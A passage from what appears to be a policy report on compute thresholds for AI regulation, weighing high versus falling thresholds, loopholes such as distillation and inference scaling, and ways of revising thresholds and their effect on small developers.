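| 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 | More than 324 |
| 10^23 FLOP | $170,000 | At least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) |
| 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | 33, and possibly 22 more (mid-2025) |

The costs assume that an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at half speed. They cover the final training run but not staff, data or failed experiments. They seem about right for larger models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would cost $57 million under these assumptions. Anthropic's comments suggest "a few tens of millions of dollars".

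The count for 10^23 FLOP comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the count for 10^24 comes from Scher and colleagues. Developers have released many models since, so all the counts are now too low. Epoch AI classes a model as large-scale only above 10^23 FLOP, so the figure for 10^22 is a minimum.

The count at 10^25 is also uncertain because many developers publish too little for Epoch AI to calculate their models' training compute directly. Epoch sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores instead, and in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is why it can't rule out 22 models that it believes are below the threshold. A regulator that relied on public information would have the same trouble telling which developers were exempt.

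### The case for a high threshold

Compliance costs are proportionally largest for small training runs. Suppose a safety review costs $100,000. That is six times the cost of the chips for a run of 10^22 FLOP, but only 6 per cent of the chip cost at 10^24 FLOP and 0.6 per cent at 10^25.

A high threshold such as 10^25 FLOP would also hardly affect open research, because few universities can spend the $17 million that a run of that size costs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among the main attractions of compute thresholds that they can single out the models most likely to be dangerous without burdening academics or small companies. But MIRI's draft starts to require two governments' consent at 10^22 FLOP, and a modest research grant could pay for a run of that size.

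The regulator also benefits, because it has fewer developers to supervise. The 33 known models above 10^25 FLOP came from 12 developers. Officials can get to know 12 companies, but not every university department with a few dozen chips.

However, the number of models above any fixed threshold grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from 10 to 80 notable models above 10^26. Its projection is about 30, roughly as many as had passed 10^25 by mid-2025. If that projection is right, a regulator that wanted to keep supervising about 30 models would have to raise its threshold tenfold in those 18 months.

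### The case for a low or falling threshold

If a threshold stays fixed, better algorithms let exempt developers build more capable models every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Matching Run A's abilities takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP today. A developer could match them with Run B's 10^23 FLOP in a little over five years at the slowest rate, or about 17 months at the fastest. The chips would then cost $170,000 instead of $50 million.

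Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft, argues that a threshold has to fall once developers can train dangerous models below it. Waiting is risky because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If copies of a dangerous model spread, inspectors would have to watch clusters of just a few chips.

Small developers can also build on larger models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that could keep a capable model under a threshold. Distillation can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a model it has already trained, saves 20 to 76 per cent. A model that would normally take 10^25 FLOP might take as little as 10^24 with distillation, or 2.4 × 10^24 with expansion.

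A developer can also replace some training with extra computation when the model is in use, for example by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less training. The savings can be larger in mathematics and coding, but they take at least 100,000 times the usual computation. These figures are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

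On that estimate, Run B's model could match one trained with 10^25 FLOP. If an ordinary answer cost one cent, each improved answer would cost $1 to $10. A company with millions of customers could hardly afford that, but someone who needed a few hundred answers to plan an attack could.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes any duty on inference, which means running a finished model. Aguirre would cap inference speed, but at 10^20 FLOP/s, about 1,500 times the speed of Run B's cluster.

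Exempt developers may catch up even without these techniques. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that returns to scale diminish, so spending far more on compute eventually buys only a small lead. Developers with little money could then build models nearly as capable as those of the largest companies, and limits on total compute would not stop them.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) predicts that many more companies will reach the frontier if larger initial training runs stop being the main source of progress. Regulators could then no longer rely on watching a few leaders. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large runs. Known training runs since then fit the prediction. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest known run has since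 grown only to about 5 × 10^26. But companies may have carried out larger runs in secret.

### Is compute still a usable first filter?

Some researchers would abandon fixed compute thresholds. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, who called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that her criticism overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is only to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer study. A measure available before training is more useful for this than a better one that comes too late.

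Heim and Koessler also doubt that small models will overtake much larger ones. Developers can apply most improvements to large models too, and some improvements work better on large models, so the ranking of models by ability would stay roughly the same as all of them improved. This is a good reason to use compute to identify the most capable models. But it doesn't show that smaller models are harmless, because a model far behind the frontier may still be able to help someone make a weapon.

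There have also been exceptions to the order, such as OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini and the later o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. But a developer can't know before training how long its customers will let the model work on a question, so the measure would lose the main advantage of a first filter, which is that it can be applied before training. Barnett is a little less worried about leaving inference out, because if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, people may be able to run it that way only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

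Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the thresholds but account for known shortcuts. For example, a regulator could count a distilled model's compute as up to ten times the actual amount. If Run B were distilled, it would count as 10^24 FLOP, which is still exempt under a threshold of 10^25 but is where MIRI's ban starts.

The most workable arrangement for small developers is probably a compute threshold, with a way to regulate unusually capable models that fall below it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with tests of ability, and the European Commission can already move a small but capable model into its upper level of regulation. Most academic groups would never have to deal with the regulator. The few whose models turned out to be unusually capable would have to do so after training, once the models could be tested.

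### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but Heim and Koessler think they can also be a reason to raise it. As training gets more efficient, more start-ups and academics can build models that the rules cover, and supervising them all becomes expensive. Cheaper chips strengthen this argument because they let more people train models above a threshold without making a model of that size any more dangerous.

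Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall. If society gets better at defending itself, for example by using AI to fix software flaws before criminals find them, the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. A threshold becomes harder to enforce as it falls, because inspectors have to find smaller sites and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, more people become able to break the agreement.

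### How a small developer becomes regulated

The simplest way to revise a threshold is to review it regularly. Anthropic's framework requires a review at least once a year, while the 2023 executive order directed the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds on a "regular basis". Regular reviews at least let small developers know roughly when the rules may change, but if algorithms improve 60-fold a year, an annual review could leave the threshold badly out of date for months.

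An expert body can act sooner. ControlAI would let an AI Safety Board set the thresholds with advice from scientists. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's director-general can change them immediately in an emergency. This is the best way to respond to a sudden breakthrough, but it is the hardest on small developers.

Suppose a student is training a model with 8 × 10^21 FLOP on 16 H100s, which takes about 12 days. The run is below the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft agreement and needs no approval. On the fifth day, the director-general lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^21. The draft requires inspectors to approve a covered run before it starts, but this one is already under way. If the student continues, the agreement would presume that the student aims to build superintelligence.

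A threshold can also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. With Grok 4 as the largest, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Run A would be exempt. Small developers would rarely have to worry, because the threshold would rise with the frontier. But it would keep rising even if smaller models became dangerous, and nobody could calculate it if the leading company kept its compute secret.

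A published schedule could lower the threshold instead. If the threshold started at 10^25 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach Run B's size after a little more than four years. The university group would have plenty of time to prepare, but a schedule set in advance cannot account for an unforeseen breakthrough.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used two other methods at different times. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an earlier draft that covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The amount of compute needed to reach that performance would have fallen as algorithms improved, so the rule would have covered smaller training runs without any official decision. A small company might have become regulated because it used a more efficient method from someone else's paper, and it would have had to predict its model's benchmark scores to know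 whether it was covered.

The final version covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if training also cost more than $100 million. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $170 million, so the cost test would exempt almost nobody. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $56 million and be exempt. The cost test therefore exempts more small developers as chips get cheaper, regardless of what their models can do.

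Whichever method a scheme uses, it can ease the transition for newly covered developers. The EU, for example, gives existing models a two-year grace period. An international scheme could let runs already under way finish under the old rules and give developers six months' notice before the new rules apply to new runs. An emergency change can't wait that long, but the authority could first ask small developers only to register, then stop only the runs it is worried about.
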